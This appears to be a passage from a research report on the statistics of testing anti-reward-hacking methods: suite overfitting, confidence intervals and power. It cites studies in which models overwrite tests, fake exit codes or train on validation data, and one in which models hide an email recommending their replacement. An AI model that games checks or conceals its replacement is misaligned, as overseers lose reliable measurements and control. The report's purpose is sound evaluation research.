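Developers already use a loop like this to repair training environments. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model from Xiaomi, describes an agent used only to find exploits. It found many that the developers had not seen during training, so they repeatedly tightened the environments and reran the agent until it found no working exploits in any of them. This is a sensible way to fix known environments, but because the developers stopped when the agent found no more exploits, the final count of zero does not estimate how many a different agent would find.

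### How much a recheck reveals

Feedback can be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. An average over five yes-or-no verdicts has six possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. The full pattern of verdicts has 32 possible values and carries up to 5 bits. Transcripts carry far more, and they show the researcher what the model did.

A team that sees only the average can still tune to the suite, but it has to search for changes that improve the average. Suppose it tests ten small changes to a monitor's instructions, one at a time. None of them changes the true hacking rate, but each shifts the rate on any particular exploit up or down, with a standard deviation of 5 points. With five exploits, the standard deviation of the shift in the suite's average is about 2.2 points. If the team keeps only the best change, its score improves by about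 3.4 points on average. If it combines every change that seemed to help, and the effects add up, its score improves by about 8.9 points on average.

With 20 changes, the gain from keeping the best one rises only to 4.2 points, while the gain from combining them doubles to 17.8, but none of this improvement is real. With 500 exploits instead of five, combining ten changes would raise the score by only 0.9 points.

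These figures assume that the team measures each change exactly. With three training runs per variant, random variation between runs would hide an effect of 2 points, and the team would mostly combine changes that happened to get good runs. Reading transcripts avoids this problem, because a single hacked rollout can be enough to identify an exploit.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* demonstrates the same process on artificial data. The labels were coin flips, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst checked 10,000 random attributes against both the training data and the held-out data, kept those that seemed to predict the label in both, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out data and about 50% on fresh data. The held-out set had 10,000 examples, so even a large test set can give inflated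 scores when thousands of choices depend on it.

### A limit on the gap

The same paper contains the ingredients for a limit on how misleading a suite can become. Start with a model that researchers fixed before anyone saw the suite, and draw k exploits independently. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent values between 0 and 1 can stray from its expected value. The chance that the suite's average is too low by t or more is at most

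e^(−2kt²).

Now let a researcher receive B bits of feedback before settling on a final model. There are at most 2^B different feedback records. If nothing else about the suite influences the researcher, each record leads to one final model, so there are at most 2^B models that the researcher could have ended up with. The chance that the suite flatters any of them by t or more is at most the sum of their separate chances:

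2^B × e^(−2kt²).

Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for t gives

t = √((B·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2k).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the suite's average is less than t below the true average. The table gives t for δ = 0.05.

| Feedback received | 5 exploits | 13 exploits | 50 exploits | 500 exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 points | 34 points | 17 points | 5 points |
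| 5 bits | 80 points | 50 points | 25 points | 8 points |
| 20 bits | No limit | 81 points | 41 points | 13 points |

A suite of five exploits provides weak evidence even on first use, and feedback makes that evidence weaker. After about 10 bits of feedback, the limit passes 100 points, so it rules out nothing. Four rechecks provide that much feedback, even if the researcher sees only the average of five yes-or-no verdicts each time.

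This limit is a worst case, because it allows for a researcher who uses every bit of feedback in the most misleading way. Real gaps can be much smaller. Picking five exploits from 100 takes about 26 bits, which gives a limit of 46 points with a 50-exploit suite, but the gap in the opening example was 2.5 points. The real gap can exceed the limit if the exploits are not independent or if the researcher learns about them other than through the counted feedback. The limit also applies to particular trained models, so luck in the training runs adds further uncertainty.

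### Why hiding part of the feedback does not rescue a small suite

If feedback causes the problem, one remedy is to reveal less of it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* introduced the reusable holdout, which compares a model's average on the training data with its average on the held-out data. The researcher sees only the training average unless the two differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold. In that case, the researcher sees the held-out average with noise added, and each such answer uses up part of a fixed budget. In the coin-flip experiment, a threshold of 4 points prevented the overfitting.

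That threshold suited 10,000 examples. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so an equally cautious threshold would be 111 percentage points for 13 exploits and 179 for five. Two hacking rates can differ by at most 100 percentage points, so the researcher would never see a held-out result.

The noise is also too large. Under the simpler of the paper's two guarantees, at 95% confidence and with a budget of one noisy answer, the tightest error limit for five exploits is 98 points, and the noise needed to achieve it averages 41 points. For 13 exploits, the figures are 61 and 25 points. Thaman's four defenses together lowered hacking by 5.7 points, and the improved monitors of Wong and colleagues lowered it by about 23 points in medical chat. Only an effect the size of their judge's 86-point reduction in biographies would stand out clearly from the noise.

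Anti-hacking training would also exhaust the budget quickly. It usually lowers hacking more on the training exploits than on the held-out ones, and in most rechecks that gap would exceed any threshold low enough to be useful.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a simpler rule for competition leaderboards. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set step, and otherwise repeats the previous best. This hides small lucky improvements, so nobody can build on them. But with five or 13 exploits, their guarantee allows an error of more than 100 points even for a single submission. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of samples needed grows with the inverse cube of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about eight times as many exploits.

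Blum and Hardt also give a practical version that sets the step from the data. If each exploit gets a yes-or-no verdict, this version reports no improvement until at least two verdicts change from hacked to clean. The step is therefore 40 points with five exploits and 15 points with 13, so a variant that truly fixes one exploit would show no improvement. If every verdict is a coin flip, a second variant that is no better than the first will still clear the step by luck on a five-exploit suite about 13% of the time.

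Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, showed that a determined competitor can overfit a small sample even through the Ladder. They simulated a leaderboard with about 40 examples and 1,000 meaningless features, then added one feature to the model per round, keeping the one that produced the last reported improvement. After ten rounds, the model's error on the leaderboard had fallen to about 0.4, although its expected error on new data was about 1. The attack took nearly 10,000 submissions, far more than a team could make if each one required a training run.

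A better feedback rule could help only to a limited extent, because Blum and Hardt prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than √(ln T / k) for T variants and k exploits, even if the researchers choose all the variants in advance. Limiting feedback still slows overfitting, but it can't make up for having few exploits.

### Why heavy reuse did little harm to ImageNet and Kaggle

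The main objection is that machine-learning researchers have reused test sets for years without much visible harm. Theorists once expected reuse to cause problems. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed that even one round of choosing tests based on earlier results can invalidate ordinary statistical guarantees. They also cited competitions on Kaggle, a platform where teams submit predictive models, as "clear evidence" that reuse leads to overfitting.

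Larger studies four years later found little of this overfitting. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that researchers had used to compare models for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new photographs, but the models kept nearly the same order, and each point of improvement on the old set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. If the drop had come from researchers tuning to the old photographs, the newest models should have lost the most.

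Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. They could almost reproduce the original accuracies by using only the easiest of these photographs. In terms of the earlier breakdown of errors, the two test sets differed more in difficulty, which affects every model, than in how well they suited particular models.

The same year, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 Kaggle competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Kaggle splits each test set in two. It shows teams their scores on the public part throughout the competition and uses the private part only for the final ranking. In most competitions the two scores agreed closely, even after as many as 35,000 submissions. The top submissions typically overfit by less than one point of accuracy.

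*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that one team in Kaggle's Higgs boson contest adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public ranking but finished eighth in the private one.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had AI agents develop models for eight tasks, with up to several hundred rounds of feedback from a validation set. Throughout, the models' validation scores stayed close to their scores on data the agents never saw. The agents did about as well when they learned only whether each new model had beaten the best so far.

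Bertran and colleagues then let agents read the individual validation examples and told them to maximize the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, that score was more than 10% better than the score on unseen data. Many of the agents had trained on the validation examples. A researcher who reads transcripts from a held-out suite has similar access, though usually no intention of exploiting it.

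*AIRA_2* (2026) reports a larger loss from reusing validation data among AI agents that compete in Kaggle-style contests. In earlier experiments, choosing each agent's final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap to agents gaming their own metrics and to repeated use of the validation set. Luck must also explain part of the gap, because choosing by test score favors submissions that happened to do well on the test.

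### Whether the same protections apply to exploits

Large test sets explain much of the good record. ImageNet's standard test has 50,000 photographs, and Bertran and colleagues' validation sets had at least 5,000 examples. For one-bit feedback with 50 submissions and up to seven improvements, they calculated error limits of 2.4 to 4.7 percentage points on 5,000 examples. The same formula gives limits of 47 to 92 points for 13 exploits, and 75 to more than 100 points for five.

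Roelofs and colleagues suggested 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against overfitting. Among the competitions where public and private scores differed most, one had a public test set of 90 examples. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, which resembles an exploit suite with thousands of rollouts but seven exploits. Roelofs and colleagues did not attribute these gaps to reuse, since small samples are noisy anyway. Their reassuring results therefore provide little evidence about test sets this small.

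Similarity between models also protected ImageNet from overfitting. If two models make the same mistakes, testing both is hardly more likely to produce a high score by luck than testing one. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were either both right or both wrong about a photograph 85% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%.

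Even nearly identical variants of an anti-hacking method may lack this protection, because hacking can emerge in one run and not in another.

ImageNet's 1,000 categories also limited overfitting. When a model gets a photograph wrong, many other answers remain possible, so the researcher learns little about the right one from the score. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, found that their best deliberate attack on ImageNet inflated accuracy by only about 3 points after 5,000 queries. Tests with two possible answers, such as exploit verdicts, are much easier to overfit, and in an exploit suite the researcher already knows that the right answer is "clean."

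Another explanation from Bertran and colleagues is that successful strategies are short. A fresh agent that received only a 32-token summary of a strategy, roughly two dozen words, usually matched the original model. Strategies that relied on memorized validation examples failed this test because the examples could not fit into the summary. But an instruction for the monitor to watch for five exploits (overwritten tests, deleted checks, copied answer files, altered inputs and faked exit codes) would fit easily. Another team could reproduce the method from that instruction and get the same excellent score on the same suite, although the method might do nothing about other exploits.

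Blum and Hardt suggested that ordinary reuse may be harmless when researchers only check whether their latest model is well above the previous best, since they are then following the Ladder without knowing it. That does not describe researchers who read failed rollouts to decide what to fix. With a suite of five exploits, blocking those five is probably easier than teaching a model not to hack, whereas on ImageNet it was easier to build a better classifier than to tune one to thousands of particular photographs.

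Larger suites would restore some of the protection. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) collected 331 environments with task-specific exploits, ranging from faked output to replaced system programs. If those exploits were independent, the limit after 5 bits of feedback would be about 10 points instead of 80, but many of them may share a weakness. Building such suites remains slow because, as *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) notes, even a reusable idea for a planted flaw needs a separate implementation in each environment.

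Published suites can also leak into training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some base models, which have had only initial training, could reproduce complete test questions and answers from public benchmarks. Such leaks can inflate a score even if researchers never tune to the test. A low hacking rate on a leaked exploit would not show that a method works on unseen ones.

No published study appears to have measured suite overfitting directly in reward-hacking research. The closest work, such as the transfer experiments in *Adversarial Reward Auditing*, tests whether a defense works in a new domain, not the effect of repeatedly reusing the same suite. To measure that effect, researchers could tune a method through several rounds of checks on one suite and compare each version's score on that suite with its score on exploits not used in the tuning. Until someone does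 this, the size of the effect in practice is unknown, and the ImageNet and Kaggle results are weak grounds for assuming it is small.

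## What a confidence interval must cover to support a claim of generalization

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions of a study, but this definition doesn't specify what changes between repetitions. A researcher could sample new rollouts from the same trained models, retrain the models with new seeds, or test them on new exploits. Each choice gives a different interval, and the widest can be more than ten times as wide as the narrowest. A claim that anti-hacking training generalizes needs an interval that accounts for all three kinds of change.

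Many papers report no confidence interval. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) now calculates most of the intervals below, but the researcher still has to decide which attempts count as independent.

### Three intervals for one result

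Suppose a suite has five exploits, and researchers sample 100 rollouts per exploit from models trained with an anti-hacking method and 100 per exploit from models trained without it.

| Exploit | Hacking rate before | Hacking rate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 30% | −40 points |
| B | 65% | 30% | −35 points |
| C | 45% | 40% | −5 points |
| D | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| E | 30% | 35% | +5 points |
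| Average | 50% | 35% | −15 points |

The simplest analysis pools the rollouts, giving 250 hacks in 500 attempts before and 175 in 500 after. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.50 × 0.50/500 + 0.35 × 0.65/500) = 3.1 points.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of 9 to 21 points for the fall. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about two in a million. Both figures are correct, but they apply only to whether these trained models would differ again on these five exploits if the researchers sampled new rollouts.

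In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population. Under that assumption, the researcher should average the repeated answers to each question instead of pooling them. In the example, that leaves five observations, the changes in the last column. Their standard deviation is 20.9 points, so the standard error of the average is 20.9/√5, or 9.4 points.

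Five observations also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the interval uses the t distribution's multiplier of 2.78 (for 4 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of exploits) instead of 1.96. It now runs from a 41-point fall to an 11-point rise, and the p-value is 0.18. Nearly all of the improvement came from exploits A and B, and five exploits are too few to tell whether new ones would behave like A and B or like the other three. With 10,000 rollouts per exploit and the same underlying rates, the pooled interval would shrink to less than a point either way, but the interval for new exploits would still run from roughly a 40-point fall to a 10-point rise.

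This paired analysis compares each exploit with itself. Miller recommends pairing because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another, so pairing usually lowers the standard error. In the example, pairing raises it from 7.9 points to 9.4, because the method worked best where hacking had been most common, which made the two columns negatively correlated. The paired figure is still the right one, because both tests used the same exploits.

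Neither interval accounts for chance variation between training runs. Suppose each column is an average over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 30 points between runs. This adds 30²/3 = 300 per column to the variance, or 600 in total. Adding the 87.5 from the exploits gives 687.5, so the standard error rises from about 9 to about 26 points. If the researchers knew the standard deviation between runs, the interval would extend from a 66-point fall to a 36-point rise. If they had to estimate it from the same six runs, the interval would extend from about an 82-point fall to a 52-point rise.

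Analyzing the results by exploit does not reveal random variation between runs that affects the whole suite. If a breakout raises hacking on all five exploits by 20 points, all five changes shift equally and the spread between them stays the same. Random variation between runs that affects each exploit separately is already included in that spread, so adding it again would count it twice. Researchers can distinguish the two cases only from the results of individual runs, so they need to keep those results separate.

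### Intervals for independent attempts

Even when attempts are independent, the ±1.96 formula gives a zero-width interval for a model with no observed hacks, because it estimates the standard error from the observed rate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of tests with 3 to 100 questions and known true scores. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often.

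The Wilson interval fixes this by calculating the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. It contains every rate p that satisfies

|observed rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For no hacks in 100 rollouts, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper end is the rate at which the observed count or a lower one would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower end is the rate at which the observed count or a higher one would have that chance. This guarantees at least 95% coverage, meaning that the interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but usually makes it somewhat wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson or a simple Bayesian interval for that reason.

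Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals both work well with small samples, but they require n independent attempts. In the example, 250 hacks in 500 rollouts give a Wilson interval of 46% to 54% for the hacking rate before the method is applied. Treating the five exploits as the observations gives 29% to 71%. Using Clopper–Pearson instead of Wilson moves each end of the first interval by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so the choice of formula matters far less than the choice of n.

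*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how using the wrong n affects confidence intervals on GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics test that generates many versions of each problem from a template. Each simulated test contained 100 problems. When the problems came from 100 different templates, intervals that assumed independence contained the true score 99% of the time. When they came from ten templates with ten versions each, the intervals contained it only 51% of the time. The average width was between 13 and 14 points in both cases, so a reader could not have detected the problem from the intervals alone.

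### Intervals that group attempts by exploit

Cluster-robust standard errors deal with this dependence without requiring the researcher to estimate a correlation. The method adds up the deviations from the overall average within each cluster, squares each total, and sums the squares:

variance = (1/N²) × Σ over clusters of (Σ of deviations in the cluster)².

Here N is the total number of attempts. If attempts within a cluster tend to deviate in the same direction, their deviations add up and the standard error grows. Miller found that clustering by passage tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Such tests have hundreds of passages, enough for the method to work well.

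With five clusters, the clustered standard error formula gives an interval that is too narrow. In the example, it gives a standard error of 8.4 points, and the usual multiplier of 1.96 gives an interval from a 31-point fall to a 1-point rise. That is more than a third narrower than the t interval, because the formula divides by the number of clusters where an unbiased estimate would divide by one fewer, and because 1.96 doesn't account for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from five values. Even if effects on different exploits were exactly normally distributed, this 95% interval would contain the true average only about 85% of the time.

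A cluster bootstrap draws whole exploits at random with replacement, calculates the average, and repeats this thousands of times. In the example, it also produces an interval from a 31-point fall to a 1-point rise. A third of the resamples leave out exploit A altogether, but none can include an exploit that the suite lacks. Qiu measured how often such intervals contained the true score, using the mathematics templates and the 12 code repositories behind SWE-bench Verified:

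| Tasks in each simulated test | Coverage of the 95% cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|
| 20 templates, 5 problems each | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 problems each | 85% |
| 8 repositories, 5 tasks each | 91% |
| 4 repositories, 10 tasks each | 82% |
| 2 repositories, 20 tasks each | 53% |
| 1 repository, 40 tasks | 0% |

With a single repository, every bootstrap resample is identical, so the interval has no width. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) advises against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items, after simulations in which nearly every version was overconfident. Arawjo's software reports no statistics below 15 items. If each exploit type counts as one item, it would report none for a suite of five or for EleutherAI's 13 held-out types.

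Statisticians have developed better corrections for small numbers of clusters, including a bias-reduced standard error called CR2 and the wild cluster bootstrap, which randomly flips the signs of whole clusters' deviations. Qiu notes that these help but still depend on the clusters in the sample. If five exploits happen to respond similarly to a method, any correction that uses only those five will underestimate the variation among exploits in general.

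Qiu instead estimates the correlation within clusters from earlier tests, then widens the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For the ten-template tests, this made intervals about 2.8 times as wide and raised their coverage from about half to 93%. Researchers with only five exploits could use an estimate from a larger collection. But Qiu warns that the correlation depends on both the model and the benchmark, and anti-hacking training may change it. In the example, the standard deviation between exploits is 17 points before the method and 5 after. An interval for the method's effect must also account for how much the change varies between exploits, which researchers can learn only by testing similar methods on many exploits.

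### Hierarchical Bayesian intervals

A hierarchical model describes the exploits and the rollouts together. In the version that Bowyer and colleagues use for clustered questions, adapted to exploits, each exploit j has its own hacking rate, drawn from a beta distribution:

θⱼ ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)).

The average rate over all exploits is θ, and d controls how much the rates vary between exploits, with a larger d meaning less variation. The researcher chooses prior distributions for θ and d, and the software combines them with the data to calculate a credible interval, which contains θ with 95% probability if the model and priors are right.

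In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with clustered questions, only the Bayesian method's intervals had the right coverage at every sample size. Cluster-robust intervals were too narrow on small tests. However, the researchers generated the data from the same model they used to analyze it, which favors the Bayesian method. When they varied the assumptions, Bayesian coverage generally did not fall below that of the ordinary formula.

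With few exploits, the prior on d strongly affects the interval. In this model, the correlation between two attempts at one exploit is 1/(1 + d). Bowyer and colleagues' prior puts the probability that this correlation is below 0.1 at about one in 8,000, so using it assumes from the start that exploits differ substantially. In the example, the five hacking rates after the method is applied lie between 30% and 40%, and a t interval for their average is 29% to 41%. The hierarchical interval would be about three times as wide. The extra width may be sensible, since five similar rates are weak evidence that a sixth would be similar, but it comes mostly from the prior. A prior that favored similar exploits would give a narrower interval from the same data, so researchers should report results under more than one prior.

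Hierarchical models can include training runs as another level, which cluster-robust formulas handle less easily. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, provides software for fitting these models to AI evaluations. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with the cluster bootstrap and reports that the hierarchical estimates of how reasoning affects performance were four times less sensitive to the data regime. Lower sensitivity is useful, but a strong prior can produce it even when the estimate is wrong.

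NIST, the US standards agency, found that a related family of models, when well specified, gave accuracy estimates similar to those from simpler methods and measured uncertainty more efficiently. These models make more assumptions, and researchers can check some of them against the data. But the rates from five exploits can't show whether hacking rates across exploits follow a beta distribution or form two separate groups.

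### What the intervals in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* cover

Thaman reports Clopper–Pearson intervals and Fisher's exact tests for every main comparison. Each scored step and each chain counts as one observation. DeepSeek-V3 hacked in 0.6% of observations (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). The interval widths are consistent with about 275 observations per model, from 240 steps and 35 chains.

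These intervals cover new attempts by the same two models, assuming that attempts are independent. Grouping by task family does not weaken the comparison here. R1-Zero's rate is higher by 11.7, 13.0, 13.2 and 15.1 points in the four families, and a t interval on those four gaps is 11.0 to 15.5 points. Thaman's interval for the difference, 8.9 to 17.4 points, is wider and probably safer, because the four gaps may be this similar partly by chance. With either interval, the results strongly support the claim that R1-Zero hacks more than V3 on tasks like these.

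Thaman also calculates that, if the families were independent, the probability of four gaps in the same direction by chance would be below 1 in 100,000. That figure must use the size of each gap, because a test of the directions alone could not give a p-value below 0.125. The result is good evidence that the two models differ on these families, but not that a fifth family with other shortcuts would show the same gap.

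The intervals do not support a claim about how training affects hacking. V3 and R1-Zero share a base model, but each comes from a single training run. Researchers therefore cannot estimate the variation between runs, and no interval computed from these data can account for it. Thaman calls the comparison observational and adds that models trained more heavily for reasoning also hacked more at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Counting DeepSeek, the direction is the same at all four developers, which is suggestive, but a two-sided sign test gives p = 0.125.

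Thaman's four defenses clearly work on this benchmark, but a different mix of models or tasks could easily produce a reduction outside their confidence interval. Together, the defenses lowered hacking by 5.7 points, with an interval of 4.8 to 6.6. Pooling the attempts of all 13 models, more than 3,000 with the defenses and as many without, gives the same interval. But the models differ greatly, and two of them never hacked on the standard tasks, so the defenses could not have helped them there. The average hacking rate without defenses also depends on which results are included. It is 6.5% in this experiment, while the 13 rates in the main comparison average 4.6%, a difference about twice the interval's margin of 0.9 points.

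### What the intervals in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming* cover

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues give 95% Wilson intervals for each model's hacking rate in each of their eight settings and for its average rate across all eight. The interval for the sales setting covers only new responses to a single prompt, while those for the programming settings also cover new problems with the same flaw.

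A Wilson interval is less suitable for two other settings. In the customer-service setting, the score is how much more often a model withholds the feedback link from angry customers than from friendly ones, with negative differences counted as zero. The email setting uses a similar score, based on how often a model hides an email recommending its replacement. A difference between two rates has more sampling error than a single rate, and replacing negative values with zero biases the score upward. If a model omitted the link in 10% of conversations regardless of the customer's mood, its score over 100 conversations of each kind would average about 1.7% instead of zero.

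The intervals on the averages leave out more, because they don't account for variation between settings. With 100 rollouts in each of eight settings, a pooled Wilson interval extends at most 3.5 percentage points either way. If a model's hacking rates had a standard deviation of 30 points between settings, an interval for its average rate across new settings would extend 25 points either way. The published intervals therefore support claims about how models compare on this suite, but not about how often any of them would hack elsewhere.

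The study measures the effect of reinforcement learning in four pairs of models from four separate training efforts, which is an advantage over Thaman's main comparison. The later model hacked more in every pair, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. Averaged over models, hacking also rose in seven of the eight settings. If hacking were equally likely to rise or fall in each setting, a split at least that uneven would have a probability of 0.07. The easy and hard programming problems share a flaw, and counting them as one setting changes the split to six of seven and raises the p-value to 0.125. The direction is consistent and the effects are often large, but an increase in seven of eight settings does not meet the usual standard for a claim about new settings.

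### The smallest p-value that five exploits can give

Those last calculations are sign tests. A sign test ignores the size of each change and asks how surprising the directions would be if every exploit were equally likely to get better or worse. The strongest possible result is that all k exploits improve. The chance of k changes in the same direction, either all up or all down, is

2 × (1/2)ᵏ.

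| Exploits, all improving | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.0078 |
| 9 | 0.0039 |

With five exploits, the p-value stays above the usual threshold of 0.05 even if all five improve. Six are enough if all six improve, but if one gets worse, the suite needs nine. In the example, three exploits improved, one got worse and one did not change. The test drops the unchanged exploit, and three improvements out of four give a p-value of 0.625. The test also drops exploits that a model can't find, since their hacking rate is zero both times.

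A t-test can give a smaller p-value with five exploits because it also uses the sizes of the changes. If all five rates fell by between 14 and 16 points, the result would be highly significant. That sensitivity depends on assuming that effects across all exploits follow a bell curve, which is doubtful for a method that may eliminate one hack and leave another unchanged. When the two tests disagree, the conclusion depends on that assumption.

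The choice of sampling unit matters as much in a sign test as in a confidence interval. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that all six models they compared hacked more with high reasoning effort than with low, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. With models as the unit, a sign test on six out of six gives a p-value of 0.031, so the overall pattern is stronger evidence than the individual comparisons. But the six models come from only three developers, and with developers as the unit, three out of three gives a p-value of 0.25. Every model also had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced hacking, so the evidence for a claim about new settings is weaker still.

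Chance differences between training runs can make the sign test significant even when a method has no effect. Suppose researchers train one model with such a method and one without, and hacking breaks out across the whole suite in half of all runs. There is a 25% chance that it breaks out only in the untreated model. In a suite of nine exploits, the method would then appear to reduce hacking on all nine, and the sign test would give a p-value of 0.0039.

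### Correcting for ten rechecks

Researchers who test ten variants have ten chances of a false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so each variant must reach 0.005 instead of 0.05. The chance of at least one false alarm is then at most the sum of the ten separate chances, or 0.05, even when the variants' results are correlated.

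A claim that survives ten rechecks requires at least nine exploits, all improving. In a two-sided sign test, nine exploits that all improve give a p-value of 0.0039, while eight give 0.0078, which is too high. If one exploit gets worse, the claim requires at least 13 exploits in total.

The same correction raises an interval's confidence level from 95% to 99.5%. This would increase the multiplier from 1.96 to about 2.8 with hundreds of exploits, but with five it doubles the multiplier from 2.78 to 5.60. The interval in the example then runs from a 67-point fall to a 37-point rise, before accounting for variation between training runs. The correction widens the interval but does not move its center, so the winning variant's reported hacking rate will still usually be too low.

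The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when variants are similar, because their false alarms tend to occur together. Arawjo recommends procedures that account for this correlation, such as the Romano–Wolf method, but only for tests with at least 30 items.

All these corrections assume that the researchers chose the ten variants before seeing any results. If a researcher reads the transcripts and writes a monitor rule for each of nine exploits, all nine hacking rates can fall, and the result then passes the corrected threshold even if the rules have no effect on other exploits. The sign test treats the exploits as a random sample on which the method was equally likely to do better or worse, which is no longer true once the researcher has designed the method around them.

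The correction, like the earlier limit based on bits of feedback, has to cover every variant the researcher could have ended up with, so counting the rechecks is not enough. If the researcher sees only how many of the k exploits each variant hacked, there are (k + 1)⁹ possible tenth variants, and guarding against a false alarm in any of them would require 59 exploits, all improving, instead of nine. If the researcher sees a separate verdict for each exploit, the number of possible variants grows faster than the p-value can shrink, and no number of exploits satisfies the correction.

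## How many exploits and training runs a claim of generalization needs

A confidence interval describes the uncertainty in a finished result. Before starting a study, researchers can also calculate whether it will be large enough to detect the effect they expect. This calculation uses statistical power, the probability that a test gives a significant result when the effect is real. A study can have high power for large effects and almost none for small ones. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, so the smallest detectable effect is the smallest one the study would find 80% of the time.

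If the standard error is known, the smallest detectable effect is 2.8 standard errors. An estimate has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true effect has to be another 0.84 beyond that for 80% of estimates to be significant.

In the earlier five-exploit example, the changes in hacking had a standard deviation of about 21 points between exploits, so the standard error of their average was 9.4 points. Five changes give a poor estimate of the standard deviation, and allowing for this raises the multiplier from 2.8 to about 3.75. This increases the smallest detectable fall from 26 points to about 35.

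| Exploits | Smallest detectable average fall |
|---|---|
| 5 | 35 points |
| 10 | 21 points |
| 13 | 18 points |
| 17 | 15 points |
| 50 | 8 points |
| 100 | 6 points |

A study with five exploits has only a 23% chance of detecting a true fall of 15 points. The table depends heavily on the 21-point standard deviation, which comes from an invented example. Wong and colleagues' improved judge achieved reductions in two environments, medical chat and biographies, with a standard deviation of about 45 points. Two environments allow only a very rough estimate, but with that much variation, detecting a 15-point fall would take about 71 exploits instead of 17.

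### Adding variation between training runs

The table assumes that researchers know each method's average over unlimited training runs. With k exploits and n runs per method, the variance of the measured change is roughly

τ²/k + 2b²/n.

Here τ is the standard deviation of the method's effect between exploits and b is the standard deviation between identical runs. The factor of 2 appears because the treated and untreated models each have their own run luck. With τ at 21 points and b at 30, the smallest detectable falls are:

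| Exploits | 3 runs per method | 10 runs | 30 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92 points | 48 points | 37 points | 35 points |
| 17 | 92 points | 42 points | 26 points | 15 points |
| 50 | 92 points | 40 points | 24 points | 8 points |

With three runs per method, adding exploits doesn't visibly improve statistical power. If the untreated model hacks half the time, three runs would give less than an 80% chance of detecting even a method that eliminated hacking, a fall of 50 percentage points. Detecting a 15-point fall would take roughly 32 exploits and 130 runs of each method.

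A stable baseline makes smaller reductions in hacking easier to detect. If hacking emerges in every untreated run and always reaches about the same rate, only the treated runs add variance. With 17 exploits and ten runs per method, the smallest detectable fall in the hacking rate is then about 32 points instead of 42.

### Why more runs cannot replace exploits

As the number of runs grows, 2b²/n shrinks toward zero but τ²/k stays the same. With five exploits and a true fall of 15 points, power is about 8% with three runs per method and 14% with ten, and it can't exceed about 23% however many runs are added.

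Psychologists have the same problem when a sample of people responds to a sample of stimuli, such as faces or words. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, showed that adding participants to such a study usually raises its power only toward a maximum below 100%, which depends on the stimuli and can be low. In anti-hacking research, the training runs correspond to the participants and the exploits to the stimuli.

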